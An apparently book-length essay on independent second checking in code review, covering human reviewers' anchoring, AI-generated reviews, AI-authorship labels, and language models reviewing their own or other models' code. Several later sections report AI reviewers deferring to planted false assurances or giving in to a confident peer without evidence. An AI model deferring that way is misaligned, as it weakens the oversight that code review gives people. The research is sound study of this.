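A code reviewer examines a colleague's solution, so she can't begin without seeing the first decision, whereas a facial examiner can study two photographs before anyone tells her what the software decided. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the colleague submits a pull request, which is a proposed change shown line by line against the old code, usually with a description and some tests. Reviewers comment on particular lines and either approve the change or ask for another version. After approval, somebody merges it into the shared software.

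### The proposed change as a first answer

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they order around midnight. A programmer adds a rule that skips a charge if the same customer has already been charged the same amount that day. The reviewer can check whether the rule compares the right amounts and handles dates properly, but she is less likely to ask why the billing program ran twice at midnight. She may also miss that a customer who deliberately buys the same book twice in a day will now pay for only one copy.

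A programmer who had seen only the complaints might have started with the billing program's timetable and never thought of comparing amounts. The reviewer sees the proposed rule, so she faces the narrower question of whether it works. She can check the code for slips, but to spot a mistaken approach she has to imagine a solution that isn't there. If this is right, *a*, the share of catchable errors that a checker misses because of the first answer, is small for slips and large for wrong approaches.

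There is little direct evidence for this. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (*Primers or Reminders?*, 2020) wrote that they knew of no study of anchoring in code review. They cite research on novices programming in pairs, who tended to stick to their initial solutions because they could not think of enough different alternatives. But those novices were attached to their own ideas, and a reviewer may find it easier to let go of a colleague's.

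The tests submitted with a change are also part of the first answer. Some of Spadini and colleagues' participants who missed a bug said that the tests had drawn their attention away from the relevant case, or that they had assumed the tests covered it. An author who misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, so that the tests pass.

### Earlier comments and votes

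Most review tools immediately show each comment to the other reviewers. Some popular open-source projects have three to five reviewers per review, so many of them can see a colleague's comments when they start. Spadini and colleagues tested how this affects the search for bugs. They had 85 developers each review one of two short changes in Java code. Nearly three-quarters of the developers had at least three years' professional experience.

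Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. A random half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind. The researchers asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible as quickly as possible.

In one change, the matching bugs were missing checks for "null", Java's marker for an absent value. A program crashes if it tries to use null as if a value were there. Reviewers often ignore this risk because they expect the code that supplies the value to have checked it. In the other change, the matching bugs were corner cases, unusual inputs for which the program returns a wrong result. Reviewers usually look for those.

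| Bug still to be found | Found by developers who saw the comment | Found by developers who saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Comment about a null check: the other missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Comment about a null check: the corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Comment about a corner case: the other corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Comment about a corner case: the null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

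The comment about null checks made developers about five times as likely to find the other null-check bug. The comment about a corner case made much less difference, which could be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of kinds of bug they would otherwise neglect, without distracting them from other bugs. They see no reason in their data to change the current practice of showing comments immediately.

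The evidence for the reminder is strong, but the evidence that comments don't distract is much weaker. On both changes, developers who had seen a comment found the unmentioned kind of bug less often. Across both changes combined, they found 63% of those bugs, compared with 71% for the others, which makes *a* about 0.12. With so few developers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the experiment can't rule out an *a* of 0.4.

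Even if the loss is real, the comment about null checks was worth having. Developers who saw it found an average of 64% of the two remaining bugs, compared with 47% for those who did not. Blind reviewers would sometimes report the bug described in the comment, which adds nothing because the team already knew about it.

The comment in this experiment was always correct, so the results don't show what happens when an earlier reviewer misdiagnoses a problem or approves a defective change without comment. An unexplained approval gives the next reviewer a reason to think the change is fine, but no reminder and no line to look at. It resembles a first mammogram reader's normal result, seen by the second reader.

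Thongtanunam and Hassan studied earlier votes in the records of tens of thousands of proposed changes to two open-source systems. According to Spadini and colleagues' summary of the study, whether a reviewer voted for a change was closely linked to the amount of earlier feedback and to how often the reviewer had worked with the change's author. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was also linked to how prone the change was to defects, although other factors mattered more.

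These links are consistent with copying but don't establish it. Independent reviewers would also agree about a change that is obviously good or bad. People who often work together may also approve each other's code more readily because they know what it needs. To isolate the effect of a visible vote, a project would have to hide earlier votes from a random selection of reviewers and compare how often each group agreed with those votes.

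### Starting from an automated review

AI systems now write review comments too, and a reviewer may see a full list of them when she opens a change. To study how such comments affect reviewing, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing by 29 professional developers. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic.

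The researchers compared 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started from a list that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this list and had ChatGPT reword it so that it would pass for the output of an ideal future tool.

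| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with a comment, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

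The extra issues in the reviews that started from GPT-4's list were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The two raters agreed only moderately, so small differences between average ratings mean little.

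Automated reviews saved no time. The increases in the table could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a saving even when the list of comments was perfect. The developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code, which explains the lack of a saving and suggests that they did not simply accept the comments, though they kept most of them (about 7 of GPT-4's 9 in an average review).

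Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased the developers, who concentrated on the places it marked and found few planted issues beyond those it had named. They infer this bias from measured counts of issues, lines and minutes, and the inference is less secure than it looks.

The number of different lines that developers commented on is a flawed measure of how thoroughly they searched. Everyone who started from GPT-4's review of a program had the same list of comments, and most developers kept most of it. Their final reviews would therefore overlap even if each developer had searched the rest of the program as thoroughly as someone without a list. A better measure would count only the comments that developers added.

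An average program had four planted issues. Developers without help found about two of these and nearly six others. Developers with the complete list kept all four and also added nearly six others. By this rough estimate, a list of correct comments did not reduce the number of other issues they found on their own.

GPT-4's review named 42% of the planted issues on average, while developers working alone found about half. If the model and the developers had missed issues independently, the two together would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). Developers who started from GPT-4's review finished with about 50%, no more than those working alone.

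Anchoring would explain this if developers stopped looking hard once they had a plausible list. Shared errors would explain it equally well, since GPT-4 may have found mainly the easy issues that developers would have found anyway and missed the difficult ones. Counting how often unaided developers found the issues that GPT-4 missed would separate the two explanations. If they found many of those issues and developers with the list did not, the list caused developers to miss them.

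The study is also small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants. They estimate that starting from GPT-4's review made no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from half the odds to double. They still advise companies to show the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. This is a sensible precaution, though it gives up on saving time.

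Developers at work are harder to persuade than those in the experiment. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% from people. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. These figures are not directly comparable with the experiment's, because keeping a remark in a review is easier than changing code in response to it. The adoption rates also don't show whether the ignored suggestions were wrong.

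### Knowing that AI wrote the code

Reviewers increasingly learn whether a change came from an AI system, because projects ask contributors to disclose it. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and 51% of those policies required disclosure, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Disclosure gives the reviewer no judgment of the code, but it may change how much they trust it.

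In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to isolate the effect of labelling code as AI-generated. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files, adapted from code that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some passages carried a note saying that "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, had generated them, along with the prompt it had supposedly received. The same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

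Participants' eyes rested longer on the labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complex passage of 25 lines and about five seconds, or a third, on a simpler passage of six lines. It made little difference on the shortest passages. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, so they conclude reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

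This reading of the eye movements is debatable, since a reviewer who goes through a passage twice in steps of the same length has arguably been more thorough. The software also highlighted the labelled passages, which could attract attention by itself, and the prompt gave people something to compare with the code. The experiment measured where people looked and for how long. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the results don't show whether the label helped them catch anything.

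In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their approach. The other 12 said they had changed what they looked for, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. Those who trusted AI more checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. If such expectations are out of date, reviewers who see the label may look for the wrong kind of problem.

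*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier experiments, which had mixed results on whether labelling code as AI-written changes reviewers' decisions. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when told that a machine had written them. Tang and colleagues found that 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and performed better on some measures, when they knew that AI had written the code. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

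Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about changes by people and changes by AI. Of these, 65% said they started with less trust in AI's work, and 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving it.

| What respondents said they do | For a person's change | For an AI's change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
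| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Refuse approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests when the logic is complicated | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the complicated logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These answers suggest that the AI label makes some reviewers act more like blind checkers, working out what the code should do instead of accepting the explanation that comes with it. Many reviewers also defer to colleagues. When asked how they check complicated logic, 52.6% said that one of their methods was to trust a human author's reasoning, while only 15.0% would trust AI output because it passed the tests. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants likewise said they read changes from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly.

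Self-reports about reviewing can be wrong. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they spent more time on it. The dermatopathologists who denied that earlier diagnoses influenced them were similarly mistaken. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers think they should do than of what they actually do.

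### The claim that review has become a rubber stamp

Coding agents are AI systems that can edit a project's files and open pull requests themselves. Many developers think human review of the agents' work is becoming a formality. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects this argument, and replies to it, from blog posts and Reddit discussions. An AI system sorted the statements, and the researchers used them to build a theory of cause and effect.

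People who make the claim argue that a programmer with agents can produce many times more code, while the amount a team can read grows only with the number of readers. One of them wrote that an engineer who faces 200 AI-written pull requests in one work cycle is "skimming, not reading". AI-written code also tends to look tidy, which "can lower the reviewer's guard", and often nobody can explain why it was written that way. Reviewers who skim learn less about the software and are less prepared for the next change, and those who no longer write code gradually lose the skill to judge it. The team then still formally reviews code, but the reviews no longer catch errors.

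Other developers in the same collection describe the opposite habit. One reads every line of AI code, treating it like the work of a confident but only moderately competent junior colleague. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims to test, and they warn that such writing overrepresents vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell.

A reviewer who approved everything would have an *a* of 1, but the claim matters even if reviewers don't go that far. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week and receives 40 changes, four of them defective. She spends half an hour on each and catches three of the four defects. Agents then triple the number of changes while the share that is defective stays the same, so she has ten minutes for each. If she now catches only half of the 12 defects, six reach users instead of one, even though she works the same hours and catches twice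 as many as before.

Testing the claim would therefore require planted defects and a realistic workload. No study here combines the two, but several measure something related. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged changes had received no human review. For changes by agents, the share was above 50% in mid-2025 and had fallen towards 14% by early 2026. The share for changes by people held steady at 14%. This counts against the idea that people have stopped looking, but it doesn't measure how carefully they look. A ten-second approval also counts as a review, so the share could have fallen just because reviewers began to click "approve".

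The result also depends on whether the developer who set an agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no reviewer other than the author. Independent review is therefore more common for agents' changes than for people's if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author. Each choice has some merit. The developer did not write the code and may spot slips in it, but did decide what the task was, and so would miss their own misunderstanding of it.

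Agarwal and colleagues also report that agents' changes attract less discussion and get merged several times faster than people's. Yu and colleagues, whom they cite, followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. This could be because the reviewers were drifting towards rubber-stamping, because the agents had improved, or because the reviewers had learned which changes were safe. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the defects that got through.

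Zhong and colleagues found that conversations in which people reviewed AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than those about code written by people. This is a poor test of the claim because the study starts from comments on particular lines, so it misses approvals without any such comment. Longer conversations may also mean that the agent misunderstood the request and the reviewer had to repeat it.

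Developers in the laboratory studies took their time. Those who received a perfect list of issues still spent almost an hour on each review, including about 17 minutes reading and writing comments, and the "AI" label made people look longer. But they had only three or four short pieces of code to review and knew they were in a study, whereas the claim about rubber-stamping concerns developers with, say, thirty changes waiting. The survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* described another way of handling the load, which is to postpone or reject AI-written changes that arrive without a clear purpose, evidence of testing or a person who will answer for them. Reviewers who do this are not approving everything, although they may still read the changes they accept for review quickly.

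The evidence so far doesn't support the strong claim that reviewers approve whatever agents produce. The weaker claim, that reviewers scrutinize each change less as the number of changes grows, is plausible but untested. Singh and colleagues' result gives it some support, since complexity made developers accept more incorrect code regardless of who had supposedly written it.

### Ways to recover some independence

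A team has to show its reviewer the change, but it can control what else she sees and when. With several reviewers, it could hide the earlier comments from one of them until she has submitted her own, as scientific journals usually do. Spadini and colleagues object that hiding comments from everybody would waste effort on duplicate reports and reduce what teammates learn from one another. Hiding them from only one reviewer would reduce both problems, and the others would still benefit from reminders like the one about null checks.

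The tool could also list the files in a different order for each reviewer. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, described by Tufano and colleagues, the 106 participants were more likely to notice bugs in the files they inspected first. Reviewers who all begin with the same file will probably all be tired by the time they reach the last one, even if they never see each other's comments. With different orders, they would be tired while reading different files.

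When an agent wrote the code, the team can require a reviewer who did not write the prompt. Seeing the prompt may still help that reviewer. In a study by Khojah and colleagues, 14 of 32 participants used the prompt during their review, and half of those treated it at least partly as a requirement, going back and forth to check whether the code matched it. This check can reveal a mismatch between the request and the result. To find out whether the request was right, the reviewer needs the original bug report, which describes the problem before anyone on the team has turned it into a solution.

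Reviewers can also put off reading the author's account of a change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents ranked eight activities by how much time they take. For AI-written changes, working out the intent from the description fell from near the top of the list to the middle, while running the code moved up. A reviewer who runs the program before reading why it is supposed to work has at least one observation that did not come from the author.

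The most thorough of these methods is to write tests from the bug report before opening the change. For the shop that charged people twice, the reviewer would read the complaints and write tests that expect one charge for a single order placed just before midnight, and two charges for two deliberate orders of the same book. The proposed change would pass the first test and fail the second, so she would discover the flaw in its approach without having to think of a better one.

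Reading the author's tests first is not a substitute. In an earlier experiment, Spadini and other colleagues had developers examine the tests before the code. These developers found more defects in the tests but no more in the program, and they reported fewer maintainability problems there. The author's tests reflect the author's understanding of the task, and tests that an agent wrote alongside its own code would likewise reflect the agent's.

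None of these experiments measured how many extra defects a reviewer finds by writing her own tests first, or how long it takes. These tests check what a program does but give little information about whether it is well designed, slow or hard to maintain. If the bug report is ambiguous, the reviewer can also misread it in the same way as the author, just as students working separately on the same anti-missile program made the same mistakes in geometry. For a change of a few lines, writing the tests may take longer than reading the code, so a team would reasonably keep the method for changes to code that handles money, security or people's data.

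## AI models as second checkers

The same language model, an AI system that writes text and code, can act first as author and then as blind reviewer. A programmer who reviews her own code remembers writing it, but a language model normally works only from what is in its current session, such as the user's request, its own earlier answers and the files it has opened. Whoever arranges the check can therefore start a new session and decide exactly what the model sees.

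### The session that wrote the work

The simplest check is to ask the model to review what it has just written. This is the least blind kind of review, because the request, the drafts and the reasoning are all still in the session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared it with reviews in new sessions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then had the model plant five errors in each, such as a calendar function that counted Saturdays as business days. Claude reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

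| What the reviewing session saw | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only if both are high. When Claude reported a real fault that nobody had planted, the report counted as a false alarm, so the middle column understates how often the reports were right.

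A review in a fresh session did clearly better than a repeat review in the old one (p = 0.004). Song had originally claimed that it also beat a single self-review and a fresh session that also saw the request, but withdrew both claims after checking the records. In one of the three self-review runs, 92% of the reported problems appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, the two leads were no longer statistically significant. The fresh session had also been far ahead only in the first run, when its F1 was 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two.

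The fresh sessions mostly answered in English and the old ones in Korean. The program that scored the reviews looked for words from the Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

The measured gain from blinding is narrow. A second review works better in a new session, but the experiment doesn't show that a new session beats a single review in the old session.

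Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested self-checking in coding agents, using seven models on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and a selection of real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In some designs, the program running the agent blocked it from finishing and prompted it to check its work again. In others, a separate model called a critic inspected the result in a fresh session and reported problems, which the agent then fixed.

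Critics raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench. When agents rechecked their own work, results ranged from a slight loss to a gain of about six points. On SWE-bench, the best self-checking design gained almost as much as the best critic (6.2 points against 6.6), but it belonged to a group of designs that raised the total cost by about half, whereas the critics raised it by at most 4%. Much of the critics' advantage was therefore their lower cost, which is unsurprising because the critic was a cheaper model than most of the agents.

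### A fresh session with the author's account

A fresh session is not necessarily fully blind. Zhang and colleagues always gave the critic the task and the agent's changes. In half of their designs, they also gave it a record of the steps the agent had taken. Each cell in the table averages the results of two critic designs.

| Test | Gain when the critic saw the changes | Gain when it also saw the working record |
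|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (percentage points) | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (percentage points) | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| VisualBench (net preference) | 22.5 | 17.4 |

VisualBench is a set of 18 tasks such as building a playable game. Human raters compared versions made with and without a critic, not knowing which was which, and the net preference is wins minus losses. Hiding the working record from the critic helped on these visual tasks, hurt on Terminal-Bench and made little difference on SWE-bench. One possible reason is that anyone can judge a game by playing it, while the state of a computer after a long series of commands is easier to understand if the commands are visible. Zhang and colleagues still recommend showing the critic only the changes by default, partly because reading the record made it 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding tests.

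They also varied whether the critic worked only from the task's requirements or was also pointed to the agent's claims about its work. On the coding tests, the critic working only from the requirements did better in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and worse in the fourth, by 2.2. With so few tasks, differences this small are weak evidence either way.

Withholding the request is riskier than withholding the author's claims. Many of Song's planted errors were wrong facts and internal contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without knowing what the user wanted. But a reviewer who has not seen the request can't tell when a well-made program solves the wrong problem.

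### Another reviewer of the same kind

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compared four arrangements in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs for 105 problems and hidden tests scored them. The pass rate was 77% without review, 77% when the model criticised and revised its own code, 77% with one reviewer in a separate session, and 75% with two reviewers who did not see each other's comments. On the 57 hardest problems, the four arrangements solved 35, 35, 36 and 34, in that order.

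Qiu and Gill suspect that self-criticism failed because author and critic make the same mistakes. A sample of 105 problems may be too small to detect a gain of a few points, but these results show no sign that separate sessions, or more of them, helped.

Other experiments found that a second look by the same model can help. Zhang and colleagues raised the average on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% with one critic to 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four, all running the same model. These gains were small compared with what the first critic added. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of 116 programming problems alone and 84.5% after a fresh session of GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote the drafts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.4% with or without review by a second session of itself.

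The difference may come from how much checking the first session had already done. Claude took an average of 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 took 39. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had caught most of the errors it could find before handing over a draft, while GPT-5.5 had left some uncorrected. If so, GPT-5.5 benefited from the extra working time, and the second session's independence mattered little. To test this, researchers would have to give the original session the same extra time and compare the results.

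### A different model or a stronger one

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the follow-up to the Claude experiment, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. When each saw only the work, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.1%, Gemini Pro 29.0% and Gemini Flash 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. None of the three differed significantly from Claude.

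In one run, a second review found more new errors when it came from a different model. A fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Adding a second Claude session raised the total to 64, while adding GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85 (p = 0.006).

This is weaker evidence for using a different model than it looks, because GPT-5.4 also found more errors than Claude when each worked alone (64, against 56, 37 and 29 in Claude's three runs). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors on which Song could make the comparison, and one review by each model found 82, a gap of about four percentage points that could be due to chance. Most of the gain over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from combining two different models.

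Other features of the experiment may have favoured GPT-5.4. Two-thirds of Claude's reviews in that run were in English and so had the scoring problem described above. GPT-5.4 ran through a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the answer files in any of its reports, but it may still have had access to them.

The benefit also varied by type of work. Given the same material, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%), but GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). A different model also introduces its own mistakes. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist.

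Xiang and colleagues tested strength more directly by having Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's programs. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to submit a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
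| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Claude passed 104 problems when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts and 106 when it worked alone, so it did about as well correcting another model's drafts as starting from nothing. The gain from its review came from Claude being the stronger model, and the experiment shows no additional gain from combining two different models.

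The breakages happened partly because only 10 of Claude's drafts were wrong, while 106 were working and could be broken by a reviewer. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5, it fixed 79% of the failing drafts and broke 6% of the working ones. A reviewer with those rates would fix about eight of Claude's drafts and break about six, which would hardly justify the review. Screening has the same problem because few of the women screened have cancer.

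The design also encouraged the reviewing model to make harmful changes. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a different one that failed the hidden tests. A human reviewer would normally have left a comment, which the author could have rejected. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether to change anything.

Zhang and colleagues let their critics run the program but not edit it, which is safer. Their single critic, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, costs roughly a fifth as much as the company's top models and is probably weaker, yet it helped them. On one task, an agent had written a pattern to pick out dates in log files and accepted it based on its own tests. The critic tried a line with the date before the internet address, and the pattern missed the date. This gave the agent a specific failure it could verify and fix, which is more useful than an opinion.

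The same data allow a rough test of whether the critic should come from a different developer than the agent. Two of the seven agents, like the critics, ran on Alibaba's Qwen models. Averaged over the four critic designs, these two gained about 13 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 on SWE-bench, while the other five gained about 6 and 7. Critics from a different company were no more helpful overall, though the agents differed in how much room they had to improve.

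### When different models make the same mistake

Song cites the broadest evidence on shared errors, an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing independently among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Comparing two models' answers would therefore catch only about 40 of every 100 questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models make more similar errors, so a pair of better models makes fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may miss a larger proportion of them.

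Song's planted errors show the same tendency. Claude found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 if they had missed errors independently. GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed, because some errors were hard for both. Similarly, in the programming experiment by Ron and colleagues, switching to another AI system did not stop the programs from failing together.

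Changing the model reduced the overlap between two reviews more than changing the session did. Song measured this overlap as the number of errors both reviews found, divided by the number that either found. Two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average. Claude's reviews in its original session and in a fresh one overlapped by 60%, so removing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors it could find. Claude overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46% and with Gemini Flash by 37%. These differences partly reflect how many errors each model found, so they only suggest that different models tend to miss different errors.

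Tests with planted errors probably understate how hard it is for a model to catch its own mistakes. Claude put the Saturday error into the calendar function on purpose, not because it had learned that Saturday is a business day. If a model makes an error because it learned something false, it may accept the same error in every fresh session.

Song had a similar problem when using fresh sessions to check the paper on cross-context review itself. One session found 15 errors in the draft, mostly in numbers and structure. A later session, told to concentrate on the references, found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. The earlier session had missed these errors even though it was blind to how the draft was written. A reviewer can't tell that a plausible name is wrong without looking it up.

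### Deferring to an earlier verdict

AI reviewers often receive an earlier conclusion along with the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and told them that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. The code was the same in both versions, but the gap between them averaged 23.5% across the models. Some models moved away from the earlier verdict.

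Labels of this kind, including ones about the author's seniority, had nearly equal effects on how many real flaws the models reported and how many false alarms they raised. In signal detection terms, the labels shifted the models' criterion but not their ability to tell safe code from vulnerable code. Howard and colleagues found the same pattern when they put labels above pairs of faces. Code-checking models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often could not point to the flaw.

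Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models notes that the models could check against the code, which a bare verdict does not allow. The notes came from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. For functions with a real flaw, the researchers replaced true notes with false assurances, such as a claim that line 12 checked a value when it did not. For repaired versions of the functions, they added false alarms that a check was missing.

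One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. By the formula used earlier, *a* is about 0.15, although the baseline here is a checker with true notes instead of a blind one. The model cleared more of the repaired functions when a note wrongly raised an alarm (79%) than when the notes were true (67%), apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

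Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested it on seven further models. False assurances again changed verdicts more than false alarms did, and they led four of the seven models to find 13 to 19 percentage points fewer of the flaws. Models seem to stop searching after a reassuring note, much as a second reader might after seeing a first reader's normal result, and to start searching after an alarm. Shahriar and colleagues' bare verdicts did not have this uneven effect, perhaps because the models had nothing to search for.

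The models could usually have caught the false assurances. In its ordinary answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate session to compare each claim with the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. They then added this check to the process and showed the reviewing model which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, detection when the model was given false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved half as much, which could be due to chance.

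Changing the instructions was less reliable. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording. On fresh functions, the gain shrank to seven points and was no longer significant. Deliberately misleading text attached to a code change can also sway AI reviewers.

Qiu and Gill found that deference also develops between two AI reviewers. They added a critic that read the first reviewer's comments and could challenge them before the author revised the code. With the critic, 87% of the 105 programs passed, ten percentage points more than with one reviewer. Some of the gain may come from repeated revision, since the author could revise several times with the critic but only once with one reviewer or two separate reviewers.

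When Qiu and Gill scored the review comments themselves on 100 real code changes, the visible pair did worst, with an F1 of 0.457 compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug, but the critic gave in when the reviewer answered confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus". They then required the critic to say whether an objection rested on specific code, and the reviewer to cite code when answering objections. The F1 rose to 0.533, the best of the methods they compared, but they measured it on the same 100 changes that had exposed the problem. Given what happened to Liu and Gao's best instruction, the new rule needs a test on changes that weren't used to write it.

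## Judging first and seeing the other answer afterwards

In commit-then-reveal, the second checker records her own judgement before she learns what the first checker decided. This lets her judge independently and still benefit from a colleague's opinion.

Suppose a second mammogram reader reads the images without knowing the first reader's opinion and thinks they look normal. She enters that answer, ideally with how confident she is, and the software locks the entry. It then shows her that the first reader wanted a recall because of the left breast. She looks at the left breast again, keeps or changes her answer, and writes down why. A useful reason names something other people can check, such as a distortion she had missed on the side view, whereas "Agree with first reader" shows only that she deferred.

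The service has the second reader's provisional answer as well as her final one. In ordinary visible review, nobody knows what she would have decided alone, so the researchers in Scotland had to infer copying from patterns of agreement. With both answers, a service that later learns who had cancer can count how often its second readers had the right answer but switched to the wrong one after seeing the first decision.

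How many errors this design catches depends on whether withdrawn objections still go to arbitration. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 50 wrong first decisions, a blind checker disputed 40 of the errors and about 48 correct decisions. Suppose that, after seeing the first answers, she withdraws 30% of her correct objections and 70% of her mistaken ones. If only the remaining disputes go to arbitration, the arbitrator gets 42 cases, and 12 errors she had caught get through. If every initial disagreement goes to arbitration, the arbitrator gets all 88 cases, and she can comment on her objections but not cancel them.

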